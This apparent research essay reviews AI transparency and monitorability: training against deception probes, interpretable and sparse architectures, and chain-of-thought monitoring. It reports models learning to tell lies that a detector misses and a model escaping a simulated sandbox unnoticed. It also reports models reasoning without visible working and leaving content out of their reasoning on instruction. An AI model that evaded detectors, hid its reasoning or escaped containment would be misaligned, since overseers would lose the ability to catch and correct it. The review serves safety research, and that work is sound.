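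Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough to keep it readable. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies a badly specified reward as another cause of unreadable reasoning. It also cites earlier work suggesting that pressure on the answer can spread to the reasoning simply because the same model writes both.

Some researchers have tried rewarding disclosure instead. *Sam Marks's Shortform* discusses three papers, from Anthropic and OpenAI among others, that train models to report their own deception. One hope is that a model that would have lied learns to tell the truth. Another is that it gains one output channel that is always honest, even if it lies elsewhere. But researchers can reward accurate confessions only if they know whether the model was deceptive. Smith and colleagues raised the same labeling problem for deception detectors.

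### Training on internal signals

A probe that reads activations might be harder to fool than a monitor that reads text. Cundy and Gleave tested this with a lie detector and about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one example, a finance chief asks an AI app whether anything unusual has happened, and the app's log shows that it recently recommended unsuitable content to children. The detector was a linear probe on one middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They trained it on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest.

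The experiment's labels rewarded lying if the detector missed it. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1, and a detected lie −1, so the simulated labelers preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. The experiment then measured whether models trained on these labels became honest or learned to get lies past the detector.

Both happened, depending largely on how many lies the detector caught. The researchers used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training reinforces the ones that score best. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, the trained model lied in 93% of its responses, nearly all of which scored below the detector's threshold. With a detector that caught 95%, it lied in 8%. The change came abruptly at a detection rate of around 70–75%.

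A stronger penalty for drifting from the original, mostly honest model also pushed lying toward zero, even with a detector that caught only about 70% of lies. With DPO, lying stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers, so the model never gets to try different lies and discover which ones work.

These honest models are less reassuring than they seem, because under the scoring rule the best possible policy was always to tell lies that the detector would miss. With accurate detectors, training seems not to have reached that policy because such lies were too rare in the data for the reward model to learn to favor them. When Cundy and Gleave used a more powerful reward model, lying generally increased. They expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, which would make evasion easier, although detectors also improve with scale. However, many of the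 evasive lies still scored higher on the detector than true answers did, so a stricter threshold could have caught them but would have raised more false alarms.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the measure remained reliable during training. The goal was to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models make with apparent confidence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checked claims using web search, and the researchers trained probes on the activations of a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, to predict Gemini's verdicts. When a probe flagged a claim, the model being trained had to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and those scores supplied most of the reward. Scoring with probes cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for scoring with Gemini.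 Developers therefore have a strong incentive to train on internal signals, whether or not doing so is safe.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model becoming more accurate. The rest came from catching and correcting false claims as the model wrote, which also improved the original model a good deal. More important here, the probes still worked after training. They picked out good corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original's. The trained model also didn't cheat in the obvious way, by making fewer checkable claims. It made 63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6 before training.

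Prasad and colleagues attribute the lack of evasion to having the probes read a frozen copy of the original model during training. The copy processed the new model's text, so the new model couldn't lower its probe scores by changing its own internals. That can't be the whole explanation, because Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model, and their policies got past it through wording alone. The incentives also differed, since Cundy and Gleave rewarded successful lies, whereas in the hallucination experiment an honest correction was the most direct way to earn a high reward. Training was also short, at 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues say that evasion might plausibly appear with more.

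## Can an architecture be transparent by design and still compete?

To design a transparent architecture, a designer picks a class of readable models, such as short lists of rules, and restricts training to that class. The risk is that no model in the class performs well enough to be worth using.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, whose lab at Duke University trains models of this kind, thinks that a good enough one usually exists. *Search versus design* gives an example of a rule list, a type of model her lab studies, that predicts whether someone will be arrested in the next two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defendant could follow every step and dispute it.

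It seems natural to assume that such simplicity costs accuracy. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives a technical reason to doubt this. A finite dataset can't single out one best model, because many different models will predict it almost equally well. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the set by a threshold on training loss. If f\* is the best model in a class F, and ε is the extra loss that users will tolerate, the Rashomon set is

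{ f in F : loss(f) ≤ loss(f\*) + ε }.

If the best model has an error rate of 10% and users will accept one more percentage point, every model with an error rate of 11% or less belongs to the set.

A large and varied Rashomon set probably contains some complicated models that simpler ones can imitate closely. Those simpler models have nearly the same loss, so they belong to the set too. Semenova and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under weak assumptions, a large enough Rashomon set must contain a simpler model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that, for many high-stakes decisions, "there is often no excuse to continue the use of black boxes".

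In *Search versus design*, Flint suggests that making models interpretable takes more effort rather than reducing their accuracy. Finding the best short rule list is a difficult search problem, whereas gradient descent is easy to run, but researchers only have to invent a good search algorithm once. Flint objects that Rudin looks for models that people can understand at sight, as they can a hammer. A 3D printer is hard to understand at sight but easy with a manual, and Flint would accept complicated models if they came with accurate manuals. Simplicity is also a weak guide to what people find easy, since they follow intricate social situations effortlessly but struggle with the much simpler concepts of abstract algebra.

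The argument is convincing for predictions from a table of personal records. It is much weaker for the systems that worried Hubinger, because a model can be simpler than a network with billions of weights and still be far too complicated to read. The prototype network, which Rudin suggests for images, has this problem. It identifies a bird by matching regions of the picture to similar regions in training images of birds, and people can look at the matches. But the early layers, which extract the features used for matching, are as opaque as those in any other image network.

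Rudin starts from the idea that different models can fit the same data equally well. This is also a source of the inner alignment problem, since some of those models may pursue the wrong goal. Rudin's answer would be to choose a model that people can read, so that they can see whether it does.

### The bitter lesson

Mark Xu's main doubt about transparent architectures was whether they could compete. In a 2019 essay, the computer scientist Richard Sutton described "the bitter lesson" of AI history, that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human insight. In *Transparency Trichotomy*, Xu infers from this that developers will use whatever turns computing power into performance most effectively. A transparent architecture therefore has to gain as much performance from added computing power as ordinary deep networks do. Xu judged in 2021 that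 no transparent architecture could compete.

MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go, was the nearest thing to a compromise. It chooses moves by tree search, exploring possible sequences of moves with guidance from neural networks. People can partly follow the search, but not the networks. One network, the "value net", estimates how good a position is, but training doesn't guarantee that this is all it computes. Xu writes that, in the worst case, the value net could be a deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer.

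Dividing a system into parts in this way could make it more competitive if the division is a good one that training alone would struggle to discover, but a poor division would hurt its performance.

Xu's second example is an electronic circuit. An engineer can normally understand a circuit by tracing the wires from one gate to the next. Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a real chip, and the result included a logic gate that wasn't connected to the rest. The circuit still needed that gate because it relied on a physical interaction that wiring diagrams don't show.

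A decision tree can become unreadable without any such trick. A person can follow a tree with five variables but not one with five million, even though each question is just as clear.

### Why the average model doesn't matter

Xu concludes that the best-performing model in an architecture has to be interpretable, not just the average one. Training selects for performance, so the stronger the search, the less the typical model matters. Suppose that only one possible circuit in a thousand relies on stray physical effects. An engineer who picked a circuit at random would almost always get a readable one. An evolutionary search that tried a million circuits would encounter about a thousand that exploit stray effects, and if one of those performed best, the search would return it.

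A short rule list avoids this problem because every list in the class is readable, including the best one. Hubinger sees this as an advantage over relaxed adversarial training, which relies on an argument about the path training takes because its overseer has to judge only the models along that path. If the whole space of models were transparent, the path wouldn't matter. He would welcome such transparency if it were achievable, but mostly expects that safety will have to depend on arguments about the path.

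In 2022, Hubinger largely left architecture out of his plan for transparency research. He thought designing transparent architectures was worthwhile and expected it to be important, but not to provide all the transparency that people would eventually need. Xu was similarly pessimistic because an architecture has to be readable whatever it learns. Xu thought it unlikely that a structure could do this and give people a solid understanding of the model without a large loss of capability.

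Both expected architecture to be useful alongside the other two routes. If a system has a separate planner, as in Hubinger's 2019 scheme, inspectors can examine a smaller, more specialized network with a specific question in mind. Designers can also aim a training penalty at one component, for instance to make the part that holds the goals corrigible (willing to accept correction). Hubinger later added that architecture could make worst-case inspection easier, at least for models that aren't deceptive, because developers could choose to train only the kinds of model their tools can handle. All of this requires each part to do only the job its designers gave it, which nobody could guarantee for MuZero's value net.

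### The price of a sparse transformer

The most direct recent test of Xu's 2021 judgment comes from OpenAI. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which are normally dense, meaning that almost all their weights are in use. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with most of their weights held at zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the network has less opportunity to spread one concept across many neurons.

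The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. One neuron detects that a mark is present, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later component copies that information to the point where the text has to close. Across the tasks, removing only the circuit badly damaged performance.

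Gao and colleagues gave better evidence that they understood one model by predicting a mistake it would make. The model computed how many brackets it needed to close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model produce too few closing brackets. It did, and such lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

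Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. Gao and colleagues consider them "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities", and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some of the inefficiency is fixable, and widening a model without adding nonzero weights made it more capable and easier to interpret. But the bitter lesson clearly applies to a method that wastes this much computing power, and Xu's judgment still holds for it.

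Sparsity doesn't remove the problem of the five-million-variable tree either. The researchers studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Even on optimistic assumptions, they expect complicated behavior in a more capable model to produce extremely large circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But anyone trying to establish that no part of a model is dangerous would still have to account for the remaining weights.

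Gao and colleagues suggest using sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two at each layer. When they altered the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text and translated the change across, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. They propose doing this for a narrow but important range of behavior, such as deception, which would take less compute than covering everything a frontier model does. The sparse architecture would then be a tool for inspecting the dense model, and inspectors would have to show that the dense model works the same way as the sparse one.

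### Transformers that have to think on paper

The ordinary transformer also has a limited transparency, without any loss of performance. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, trace it to how information moves through the network. A transformer produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes one pass through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use results from the layers below it, including those for earlier tokens, but never from the layers above. The model can return a finished result to the bottom of the stack only by writing it as a token and reading it back.

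This limits how long a chain of reasoning can stay hidden. Suppose a model has 60 layers and a problem takes 600 steps, each of which depends on the one before. If each layer can do one step, a single pass completes 60 steps. The model needs ten passes, so it has to write something down at least nine times between passes. If dangerous plans require long reasoning, part of that reasoning has to appear in the text.

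However, the architecture does not require the text to make sense to people. Korbak and colleagues attribute its readability to training on human language, and acknowledge that a model could in principle use words with meanings of its own. A model might also write down the innocent part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part internally. Some harmful actions may not need much reasoning at all. The guarantee therefore covers only tasks that need more reasoning than the model can do internally, and it covers fewer tasks as models learn to do more reasoning internally.

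Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated that frontier models could do at most about three minutes of human-equivalent reasoning without a chain of thought. That might be enough to decide whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to plan a long deception. Redwood expected the limit to reach about 25 minutes by 2030 if the existing trend continued.

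Astra seems to have reached that level in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated. According to the institute's figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best result from any model tested earlier was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and estimated 15 to 40 minutes, though Astra did so well on them that anything from 8 minutes to an hour is plausible.

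The institute also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

People can watch what a model does instead of reading what it writes, but watching is getting harder too. Researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions, not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

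### Did the architecture change?

Korbak and colleagues had warned that a new architecture could let models reason at length without writing, and Astra may be a step in that direction. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* discusses a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers several times before writing anything. Looping adds steps that nobody can read. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI responded that the company's current models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. The post describes this as fairly reassuring, since 32 layers used twice should be no harder to monitor than 64 layers used once.

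A factor of two may still matter a good deal. The post cites a rough estimate that 30% more layers doubles the length of task a model can do without writing. By that estimate, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long, though repeating old layers presumably helps less than adding new ones. Geoffrey Irving of the UK institute argues, after consulting specialists in circuit complexity, that limiting depth is of little use unless the limit is very low. The post also gives a more reassuring estimate that doubling a model's ability to evade monitors in one sabotage test would take six to eight times as many layers.

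Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worries that OpenAI may be using a small number of loops for now and could easily increase it. Published research doesn't settle whether more loops would be worthwhile. One model with 3.5 billion weights averaged 32 loops, but the largest looped model described in that research, with 20 billion weights, uses only two.

Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and said this was not intentional. Looping may not be the main cause. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that some architecture changes improve reasoning without written text, but so does lower perplexity, meaning better prediction of text. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought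 monitorability*, collects further evidence that lower perplexity and better reasoning without written text consistently go together. It would be much harder for developers to forgo better prediction than to forgo loops, because improving prediction is a large part of how they make models more capable.
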